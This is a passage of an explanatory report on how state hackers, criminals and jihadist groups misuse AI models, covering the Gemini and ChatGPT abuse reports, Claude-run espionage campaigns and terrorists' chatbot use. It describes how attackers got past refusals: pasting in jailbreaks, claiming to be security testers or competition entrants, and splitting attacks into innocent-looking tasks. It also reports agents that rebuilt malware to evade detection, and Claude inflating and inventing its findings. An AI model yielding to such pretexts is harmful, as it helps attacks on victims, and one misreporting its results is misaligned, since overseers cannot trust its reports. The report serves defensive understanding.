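A year later Google published a much broader survey, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), which examined how groups its analysts already tracked had used the Gemini chatbot. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. Google found that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, and it counted groups that run covert influence campaigns separately.

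| Country | Hacking groups using Gemini | Influence groups using Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| China | More than 20 | 3 |
| Iran | More than 10 | 8 |
| North Korea | 9 | None listed |
| Russia | 3 | 4 |

The total in SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs* includes only hacking groups from these four countries. Google gave no figures for other countries, so the full number was higher.

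China had the most groups, but Iran's were the heaviest users. One group, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hackers' use. It researched defence experts and known software flaws, and wrote phishing material, asking for translations into fluent English. Iranian influence groups wrote three quarters of the prompts that Google tied to influence campaigns, mostly to draft, translate and rephrase articles and posts.

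Chinese hackers' requests resembled those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine work, but some involved other people's networks. North Koreans used chatbots to research salaries and draft cover letters, probably for a scheme in which thousands of North Koreans take remote jobs at Western companies under false names and send the wages home.

Russia's hackers hardly used Gemini, and most of what they did with it looked harmless. Google suggested that they might be avoiding platforms that Western companies can monitor, running models on their own computers, using Russian products or preferring another Western chatbot. Google could not tell from its data which of these explanations was correct, and under most of them, low use of Gemini would be a poor measure of how much Russian hackers used AI.

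Google's main finding, like OpenAI's, was that the groups were becoming more productive but were not developing new capabilities. For skilled hackers, Google compared Gemini to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that save them from writing everything themselves. Less skilled hackers could learn from Gemini and build tools sooner.

Gemini's refusals contributed to this result. The model helped with common tasks but declined more elaborate or openly malicious ones. Some hackers pasted in jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards) that they had found online. These failed, and in one case the group gave up. Google was therefore measuring what users who were not very persistent could get from a guarded model, which may be less than the model was capable of. By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had described a hacker linked to China who got around a refusal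 by claiming to be taking part in a hacking competition.

### Two operations from China

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes two operations that probably originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese and were active during office hours in mainland China. Neither operation broke into computers, and OpenAI did not establish that the Chinese state ran either one.

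OpenAI called the first "Peer Review". Its operators used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for a tool that would scan social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. They claimed to have sent the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain, but OpenAI could not verify this. One user also asked ChatGPT to debug code for the tool, which was meant to use another company's open-weight model for the analysis. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had run the code.

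The second operation, "Sponsored Discontent", produced Spanish-language articles about social problems in the United States, usually by asking ChatGPT to translate and expand articles already published in Chinese. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador ran them, often on the same day. OpenAI had not previously seen a Chinese influence operation place long articles in the Latin American press. It rated the operation's spread at four on a six-point scale, meaning that the operation had reached mainstream media.

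The operators had probably paid for at least some of the newspaper space, since one article was labelled as sponsored and they had asked ChatGPT to translate what looked like receipts from a news organisation. They could also have paid a translator and a copywriter to do the work ChatGPT did. The same accounts had written short posts attacking a Chinese dissident, which attracted almost no attention on social media. The articles seem to have reached more people because newspapers published them.

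### What a developer can learn from its accounts

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google mostly looked for groups that someone had already identified. OpenAI's three hacking cases from October 2024 all began with outside tips. In one, a Chinese group called SweetSpecter had sent malware to OpenAI employees, and investigators then found ChatGPT accounts using the same servers. A group that kept its chatbot account separate from its attack servers would have been much harder to find. Salmon Typhoon's questions about world affairs would have looked innocent coming from anyone else. These reports can establish that state-linked groups used the models, but the number of groups they identify is a minimum.

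The accounts also show only part of each operation. OpenAI observed that groups usually used its models after they had obtained email addresses and other basics, but before they released the finished malware or posts. "No new capability" is therefore a judgement about the requests and the answers. Neither OpenAI nor Google measured what the hackers achieved with the answers.

OpenAI can see the middle part of an operation unusually well, though. An Iranian group that it calls STORM-0817 pasted in the code of unfinished spyware for Android phones, which revealed the server that would control it. The group was also testing a tool for collecting Instagram data on a journalist critical of the Iranian government. Suspected North Korean hackers described in the February 2025 report revealed web addresses from which they were distributing malware that security companies had not yet seen. OpenAI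 passed the addresses on, and several companies' products now detect the files. Some of the North Korean accounts behaved like Emerald Sleet, so the ban of February 2024 had probably not kept the group away for long.

### Fewer hours for the same work

The groups may have done more damage even if the developers were right that they gained no new abilities. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, of which it solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the models of early 2025 mainly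 added speed and scale. Part of their data came from Google's own Gemini survey, so their conclusion is not fully independent of the developers' reports.

A language model can increase harm by saving hackers time, even if it doesn't let them do anything new. A hypothetical phishing team has 1,000 working hours a month and spends 10 on each target, including 4 on research and writing. It reaches 100 people and fools 4% of them, or 4 people. If a model halves the time spent on research and writing, each target takes 8 hours, so the team reaches 125 people and fools 5. The gain would disappear if the machine-written messages fooled only 3.2% of people, or if the team had only 100 people worth writing to. Spies who want the correspondence of a few ministries may already be able to reach all their targets, in which case the saved hours would lower their costs or free them for other work.

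Experiments with phishing suggest that the savings can be large. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) puts the cost of a personalised email at less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a study with human subjects, estimates what an attacker would earn per hour. Having an expert write the messages was worth the expense without AI, but once AI was used, full automation earned more than having a person help, because the person's time cost more than it added. The estimates are probably too high because they leave out the work of turning a click into money, and profit is a poor measure of what a spy wants. They still contradict the analysts' reasoning of 2020, when the need for a person to check the output seemed to limit an operation's growth.

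The best real case in these reports is an influence campaign that OpenAI named "A2Z". It praised the government of Azerbaijan, and OpenAI suspected a commercial operator. The campaign used OpenAI's models to run about 150 accounts on X and Facebook in many languages, which OpenAI thought would previously have taken a large team. When OpenAI cut off the campaign's access in early June 2024, the accounts it had identified stopped posting. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their posts seemed to come from another developer's model. For nearly three months, the operator apparently could not or would not have people do the work instead. Most of the posts had attracted little or no reaction, so the extra output probably did little harm.

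A large enough saving can also give attackers a new ability. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that an expert can take months to find a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and that such costs have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. A model that cut the work to days would save a state agency money and could let a small group attempt such an attack for the first time.

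The developers' findings covered the models of 2023 and 2024 and soon became outdated. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group withdrew its judgement that attackers used AI only for productivity, after finding malware that queried a language model while running. That autumn Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that AI agents had largely carried out. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews the abuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still finds that attackers mostly use models to speed up familiar work and rarely for novel attacks. But it also records JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself.

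## Espionage campaigns run by AI agents, 2025 and 2026

In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google described state-linked hackers who asked chatbots for help but did the hacking themselves. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that used agents running on Claude to do most of the hacking, while its own people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state, but did not publish its reasons for the attribution.

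### Thirty targets and a handful of breaches

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Investigators confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, some at major technology companies and government agencies. If "a handful" means four or five, the group breached about one target in seven, but nobody knows how many a similar team would have breached by hand.

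The group reached Claude through accounts on the hosted service. It used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets the model run commands on a computer. It built software around Claude Code that divided an attack into small tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. The copies mostly ran free programs that professional security testers use. The group wrote little malware and put its engineering work into connecting existing tools to the model.

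Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got round this by claiming to work for security companies testing defences, and by giving Claude separate tasks, none of which revealed the whole plan. The attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. The company then spent ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning victims and the authorities.

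### Where people stepped in

The operators approved the move from scouting a target to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep. Between these decisions, Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords, searched databases and sorted the contents by their likely value to an intelligence service. It also kept written records, which let one operator take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

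Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the number, pace and pattern of requests, which reached several per second, far faster than a person could type. In one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In a theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the total working time was therefore between 1% and 14% in each example.

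The estimate of working time shows how much labour the group saved, but it doesn't show that the campaign could have run without skilled people. People had picked the victims and built the system beforehand, and the attack could not go ahead until the operator approved it.

Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the operators had to check every claimed result.

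OpenAI's researchers made a similar argument about propaganda bots in 2020, but it is weaker for hacking because software can do much of the checking. A program can detect a false password by trying it, for example. It is harder to test automatically whether a stolen document is worth having, and a person still made that decision in GTG-1002's campaign.

### Doubts about the account

Several security researchers were sceptical of the report Anthropic published in November 2025. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, argued that the hackers had invented nothing new. Critics also complained that Anthropic had released no technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other companies could use to search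 their own records for the same hackers.

Critics were right that Anthropic's November 2025 report contains no technical indicators, so outsiders cannot test its account of who the hackers were or how much the model did. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it used the report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence. It did publish technical indicators when it disclosed its main Russian case in September 2026.

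Anthropic and its critics disagreed less about the campaign's novelty than it seemed. Anthropic had stressed that the group relied on common tools, and concluded that others could easily copy the method. In a June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues, who work for the company, counted 30 hacking techniques in GTG-1002's activity. This was about as many as they found for dozens of users they rated as medium risk, yet they gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. They considered the campaign novel because an agent linked the techniques into one operation and decided for itself what to do next. A count of techniques doesn't show this, because a user who asks Claude about thirty techniques gets the same count as one whose agents carry them out.

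Tentler doubted that the models could do this at all, and later evidence has mostly gone against him. At first, the only evidence was Anthropic's own account. In February 2026, CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* reported that Google still had no case of a state group automating large parts of an attack with Gemini. By May, Google had found suspected Chinese hackers running agents against companies in East Asia, and by November it was describing attacks with no operator at any stage. These findings make Anthropic's account much more plausible, but they don't confirm the 80 to 90% estimate or the link to the Chinese state.

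Anthropic wrote that the system gave GTG-1002 a scale usually associated with state campaigns. If GTG-1002 was a state group with other teams waiting to take over its access, it could already have worked at that scale by using more people. The comparison is therefore more useful for judging what a weaker group could do with the same system than for judging what GTG-1002 gained.

The group might also have been able to use another model. Anthropic thought the case probably reflected how attackers were using other leading models, though it could see only how Claude was used. If Anthropic was right, Claude's availability made little difference to the group. But Google did not find a similar case involving Gemini, which is some reason to think that the alternatives in late 2025 were less suitable or had safeguards that were harder to get past.

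### GTG-20006 and the hunt for drone technology

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed a second state campaign, by an actor it calls GTG-20006. One operator, a Russian speaker, used the name "JackPoterz". Anthropic found that his methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, and that its attribution was consistent with public reporting that ties the actor to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29.

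The investigation identified more than 20 target organisations, but this is not a count of breaches because it includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or scouting. Most were ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

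Several of the attacks succeeded. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers then spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied its parts and what an unannounced product would do.

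The group also targeted individuals. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' connections to its own servers so it could put malware on their phones and laptops. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It also took over WhatsApp accounts, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Microsoft had published its own account of the hotel method in July 2026, so part of this campaign has outside confirmation, unlike GTG-1002's campaign.

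### What the Russian group's agents did

GTG-20006 used AI at every stage. Agents researched targets and built lists of people to deceive. They registered web domains, set up the servers behind them, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Under the operators' direction, they ran commands on victims' computers, collected passwords and moved through networks. They also sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

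People chose the targets, directed the intrusions, and otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the written instructions the agents followed. Anthropic gave no percentage for the division of labour, though it had given one for GTG-1002.

GTG-1002 relied on free tools, while GTG-20006 started with a custom set that included two families of Windows malware, a kit for attacking phones, a program for stealing saved passwords and a console for managing captured accounts. Its agents maintained and changed these tools during the campaign.

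If Anthropic's attribution is right, the Russian hackers belong to the organisation behind the SolarWinds break-in of 2020, which happened before any language model could have helped much. They already had the skill, money and patience, so it is hard to argue that they depended on Claude. Claude let them replace their tools sooner and run more operations at once, though Anthropic did not estimate how many more.

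### Why defenders may now bear the cost

The feature that worried Anthropic most was a loop for replacing malware. When a security company finds a malicious program, it writes a signature, a description that its products use to recognise and block that program on every customer's computer. The hackers must then write a new program. Signatures have therefore made spying more laborious, because one analyst's work can make a tool useless after a team spent weeks building it.

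GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If so, other agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The new version then went to the servers that would deliver it to victims.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an analyst needs 5 hours to write a signature that detects a piece of malware, and a programmer needs 50 hours to write replacement malware. Each detection then creates ten times as much work for the hackers as for the defenders. If agents can produce the replacement with half an hour of human attention, the defenders do ten times as much work as the hackers, and each new detection adds to their disadvantage.

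Anthropic says only that capable attackers can now achieve this reversal "at least in theory". It did not report how long a rebuild took, how often one succeeded or how long the new versions stayed hidden. The argument also applies only to signatures. A company that watches for unusual behaviour, such as an employee's account suddenly exporting a whole mailbox, may still notice an intruder whose malware is new. The loop ran on a hosted model, so Anthropic could interrupt it by closing accounts, though only until the hackers found other accounts or another model.

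### How much skill still matters

Anthropic concluded from the cases in its September report that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. For decades, investigators had treated a complex operation as a likely sign of a state. The company argued that agents had closed the gap in labour and tools between state services and individuals, and that public software like PentAGI, a free system for running hacking agents, now reproduced much of what GTG-1002 had built for itself.

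The criminal cases support this on speed and scale. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang stole more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which can be used in place of passwords, from the systems of over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work. In another attack, agents went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) also describes a Chinese-speaking operation, partly run by undergraduates, that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic called these findings "possible", so some may not have been usable flaws.

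The two groups also chose their targets differently. The ShinyHunters affiliates looked for any company with a weakness and then for data they could sell or use for extortion. The Russian group wanted particular people and a particular kind of drone, and was prepared to go through a hotel's Wi-Fi supplier to reach its targets. One ShinyHunters affiliate, who used agents to run a large operation quickly, was also careless enough to leave a server address and several access tokens exposed.

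Investigators can still use these differences. Anthropic itself tied GTG-20006 to Russia partly by its methods and choice of targets. The company's claim about sophistication is convincing if it means only that the number of victims and the quality of the code no longer point to a state, since other features of an attack still can.

Guru and colleagues tested the claim in their study of 832 banned accounts. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed and the actual or possible harm. The correlation between users' technical skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill therefore accounted for about 8% of its variation. Removing skill from the formula left the six highest-ranked users in the same order.

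The number of techniques was an equally weak guide to a user's score, with a correlation of 0.27. The choice of product was too, since four in five users had worked with Claude Code. The best marker of a high score was using the model for lateral movement, which means going from one computer in a victim's network to others. Only 54 users did this, and they averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. Far more users, 560 of the 832, used the model to help write malware.

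These results fit Anthropic's view that what users have the model do now matters more than what they know. But the pattern comes partly from the scoring method, which gives extra weight to activities such as lateral movement, so users who did these were bound to rank higher. The score also does not predict success, so an unskilled user and an expert could receive the same help and the same score even if only the expert could get into the network. To show that the skill gap had closed, researchers would need to know how often unskilled users and experts each succeeded.

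### Hultquist's case that criminals gain more

In February 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told CyberScoop that AI would on average help small criminal outfits more than state-sponsored hackers. Agents work fast and on many targets at once, but they also try many things in quick succession, which defenders can notice. A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for two years may lose more from early discovery than he gains from speed.

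Criminals can accept that trade-off. A gang that steals data to demand a ransom has to announce itself to the victim anyway, and it can take money from any company, so it doesn't need to break into a particular one. If defenders catch it in nine networks out of ten, it can still profit from the tenth. Small gangs also have more to gain from extra labour than state agencies, which can hire people.

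GTG-1002 partly fits this reasoning. Its agents sent requests at a rate no person could match, and the length of the attack helped Anthropic find it. GTG-20006 fits less well, because it used AI to stay hidden. Its agents rebuilt malware to escape detection, and when it took over WhatsApp accounts, it suppressed the signals that would have alerted victims that someone else was reading their messages. Agents make noise when they scan and probe, but not necessarily when they write code, study targets or sort documents.

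Hultquist was talking about averages, so one careful state group does not refute his view. Several more would seriously weaken it. Such groups would also be the hardest to find, so the published cases probably overrepresent noisy attackers and understate what states gain from AI.

### Google's reports through 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group published four reports on attackers' use of AI in 2026, and its judgement changed considerably between the first and the last.

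| Report | Most automated activity described | Google's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | A Chinese group tried out an agent tool while planning attacks on US targets | No breakthrough in capability |
| 11 May | A suspected Chinese group ran agents against a Japanese technology firm | Models had begun to take part in attacks, beyond giving advice |
| 8 September | Criminals planned and ran a mass theft of passwords in under six hours | An incremental shift |
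| 16 November | A system turned security updates into attacks without an operator | First attacks automated from start to finish |

In February most state hackers were still using Gemini as an assistant. One Chinese group, UNC795, used it several days a week to fix code and do research, and Gemini refused when the group asked for openly malicious tools. By then Google could connect some of this use to real attacks. For example, an unidentified group used Gemini to look up email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them, in a campaign against Ukraine and the defence sector.

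The May report described what Google believed was the first zero-day attack developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. The attack bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular tool for managing computer systems, though an attacker would still have needed a valid password. Google Threat Intelligence Group found the flaw while analysing the criminals' attack code and alerted the tool's maker. This warning may have prevented the attack.

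Google inferred AI's role from the program's textbook formatting, its long explanatory notes and a severity rating that the model had apparently invented. These features make it likely that AI wrote the program, but they can't show how much of the discovery was the model's work rather than the criminals'. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini.

The North Korean state group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Google thought the resulting collection of attacks would have been impractical to manage without AI. Its May report also said that malware used against Ukrainian organisations contained harmless-looking code that a model had added as padding. In one program, this code checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time.

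SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* names TeamPCP as the group behind the six-hour theft in the September report. TeamPCP gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions, and agents then scanned for weaknesses, fixed problems as they arose and collected thousands of passwords and keys. The group ran the operation from a victim's cloud account, which made the traffic look legitimate. The operation was on the scale of a larger and richer organisation's work, which supports Hultquist's view of who benefits.

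Hultquist now assumed that every attacker was using AI in some way and benefiting from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. State groups had also expanded their use of AI, and one Chinese group had hosted its own model in hijacked cloud accounts. But Google described the change as gradual. It had not seen anyone deploy a fully autonomous system for exploiting zero-days, SecurityBrief Asia reported.

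### The attack without an operator

Ten weeks later Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its researchers had found an exposed server holding a system they called exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how several agents compared widely used software before and after each security update, identified the flaw it had repaired, then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw. The system combined leading commercial models with models running on the hackers' own computers.

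There is little evidence of who ran it. Notes in the code were in Russian, and data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Google did not name a group or a state. The targets don't look like those of an intelligence service, but that is a guess based on one server.

"Without a human in the loop" also needs some care. Google grades the use of AI in attacks by stages, and Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that the company placed the current threat at Stage 5, in which models carry out several parts of an attack and at least one human operator is still involved. Somebody had built exploit_agent and supplied it with access to models. Google's claim is best read as meaning that nobody directed the individual steps between a software update and a break-in. (Researchers had already given JadePuffer, the ransomware operation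 of July 2026, a similar "first".)

In the November finding, Exploit_agent attacked flaws that the software's maker had already fixed, on computers whose owners had not yet installed the update. It did not need to discover a zero-day, so the finding differs from what Google had not seen in September. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes Hultquist as saying that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

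Speed alone can still let hackers into networks they could not have reached before. Suppose a company installs each update ten days after its release. Hackers who need two weeks to turn an update into an attack will be too late, because the company has already fixed the flaw. If an AI system does the same work in a day, they have nine days to break in.

How often this succeeds is unclear. The server held data stolen from victims, but Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had breached. Some attacks written by AI failed, and the tools often left traces that security teams could recognise. The makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, repaired two flaws on 21 October. Hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

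Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. AI may explain much of that rise, but one month is little evidence, and the count does not show which flaws a model found. A group linked to China was still building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. Google's evidence suggests that the Russian-speaking hackers were already running a similar system unattended.

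### The warnings of November and December 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached conclusions similar to Hultquist's. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Horne expected the rise to come from old weaknesses, which attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale, rather than from new methods. Software makers were then fixing a record number of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation.

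Three weeks later the agency did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Hackers had attacked organisations in several sectors with agent systems originally designed to test defences. Martin gives no figures for the size of the rise. The agency blamed the wide availability of these systems, cheap open-weight models, and resellers who illegally sell access to hosted models.

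The NCSC judged that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability", but it also wrote that the tools contributed to "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the first is about what kinds of things an attacker can do and the second is about how much he can do. The agents were faster and more thorough than a person working by hand, learned immediately from failure, and cost little to run. They might find, within minutes, a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that nobody had noticed for years.

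Such attacks were noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be quieter. It added that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But the agency could only judge the attacks it knew about, and it might have missed a campaign as careful as GTG-20006's. Within a week, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) took a sharper tone, warning that the progress of the leading models changed the risks for every organisation.

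The FBI had warned that both states and criminals were using Artex, which the NCSC singled out as the most prominent agent system. Martin notes that attackers had reportedly used it in October to break into the European Commission. Newsweek reported that the FBI issued a further warning on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. When spies and criminals use the same free software, investigators who find it in a network learn little about which of them was there.

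## Jihadist groups, lone attackers and a missile workshop in Yemen

State-linked hackers do nearly all their work on computers, so an AI agent can take over much of it. Terrorists also need people, materials and a place to prepare, which a language model can't supply. Supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda first used models for propaganda. There is now better evidence that attackers and armed groups have asked models for help with violence.

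### Propaganda and shared advice

Until recently, extremist groups used AI mainly to make videos, memes, podcasts and disinformation, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). They also used it to translate and transcribe existing material. A Global Network on Extremism and Technology publication (GNET, 2025) reported that Islamic State's West African branch was using AI to edit videos and written messages, and described African groups' use of AI as new and not very sophisticated. Klepper's Associated Press article *Making nightmares into reality* (December 2025) described Islamic State and other militant groups around the world adopting AI.

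CTEC showed in 2019 that a fine-tuned GPT-2 could imitate extremist writing, and current models write far better. Generating text and video with them saves propagandists work. It is much less clear that the extra material brings a larger audience or more recruits, because everyone else can produce more too and people's attention is limited.

Supporters also teach each other how to use the models. In 2025 *Voice of Khorasan*, a magazine of Islamic State's branch in South Asia, published guidance on using AI. Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found channels on the messaging app Telegram devoted to the subject. Members shared prompts and links to whole conversations, helped each other get the answers they wanted from chatbots, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. This makes a developer's job harder, because a method that works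 for one person soon reaches the rest of the channel, and a shared account mixes several people's questions.

Moustafa Ayad of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told DW that some jihadists use AI to make TikTok dance videos, while a dedicated group tries to jailbreak models for help with operations. There is less evidence of practical results, but researchers believe that JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, used AI to help modify its drones.

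Much of the evidence concerns propaganda, partly because groups publish it. A question typed into a chatbot stays private unless the developer notices it, the police seize a phone or somebody talks about it.

### The plots of 2025

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, used a database of plots and attacks planned with AI and saw a notable rise that year. Plotters used AI to learn about subjects ranging from explosives to avoiding detection, create images of the attack they had in mind, and refine their plans in conversation. DW reports such attacks and foiled plots in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria.

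Security agencies seldom release plotters' conversations with chatbots, so outsiders usually can't tell what a plotter asked or whether the answers helped. Details from two cases suggest that the chatbot made little practical difference. In one, a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland, in May 2025 after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT may have improved the manifesto, but earlier attackers wrote theirs without a chatbot, and a stabbing takes no technical knowledge.

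In the other case, the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to generate pictures of burning cities and had asked about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a fallen cigarette. Neither request would help anyone light a fire, but both are useful to investigators trying to work out what he was thinking.

A chatbot could still affect an attack by encouraging the attacker. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, when he was carrying a crossbow. He had talked to a chatbot that he treated as a girlfriend about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Klein argues that AI can speed up someone's turn to violence by validating their grievances, before they have looked up anything practical. But she sees no clear evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists.

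Information matters more for bombs, because an untrained person can easily fail or die. Instructions are already online, as Rueben Dass of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore points out. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, therefore compares a model's help with what the plotter could otherwise get. By that measure, a chatbot that repeats a manual adds very little, but one that can tell a plotter why his attempt failed may add a good deal, since a manual can't answer questions. Adam Hadley, the director of the online watchdog Tech Against Terrorism, compared this kind of help to having "a bomb-making coach". Public information about the 2025 plots seldom shows which kind of help the plotters got.

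*AI and Bomb Plots* also considers whether AI could make plotters harder to catch, either by advising them on secrecy or by reducing their need to contact other people. Islamic State used to rely on what researchers call virtual planners, members in conflict zones who guided attackers abroad through social media. Dass thinks lone attackers have to some extent turned to chatbots for this support. A plotter who writes to a stranger risks reaching an informer or having the message intercepted, and using a chatbot instead removes that risk.

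But a company that hosts a chatbot also keeps a record of conversations, which no company has when someone uses a downloaded model. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings increasingly include conversations in which suspects asked for bomb-making instructions or for justifications of an attack. Such a record can prevent an attack only if the company notices the conversation and alerts the police in time. The Canadian province of British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who carried out a mass shooting at a school there in February 2026.

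The rise that Broekaert and Webber noted can't show that AI is causing attacks, because the general public also took up chatbots in those years. Suppose a region has 50 plots every year, and the share in which plotters consult a chatbot grows from 10% to 40%. The number of plots involving AI would rise from 5 to 20 with no change in the total. Dass expects something like this, with many more attacks that involve AI in some way but not necessarily more attacks overall.

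### Chatbots in Boko Haram's camps

The most detailed account of an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who studied Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. The movement has two rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she says people were willing to talk because she had worked on the case for almost a decade.

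Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, but the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The earlier dates may be when the events described in the interviews took place, since ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the group in 2024. If so, most of what they recalled involved models much weaker than those of 2026.

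The former members said the group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They recalled that it asked about captured military equipment, faulty weapons and bomb design before an attack, sought tactical advice during the fighting, and used the models afterwards to review what had gone wrong. Other requests were mundane, as the title of eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* suggests. One former fighter said the group sent 200 men on one attack and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

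Few fighters could use the tools themselves. Both factions had set up specialist units that questioned the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Lower-ranking men passed their questions up and got answers back. Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders, sometimes bringing laptops. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks similar training probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

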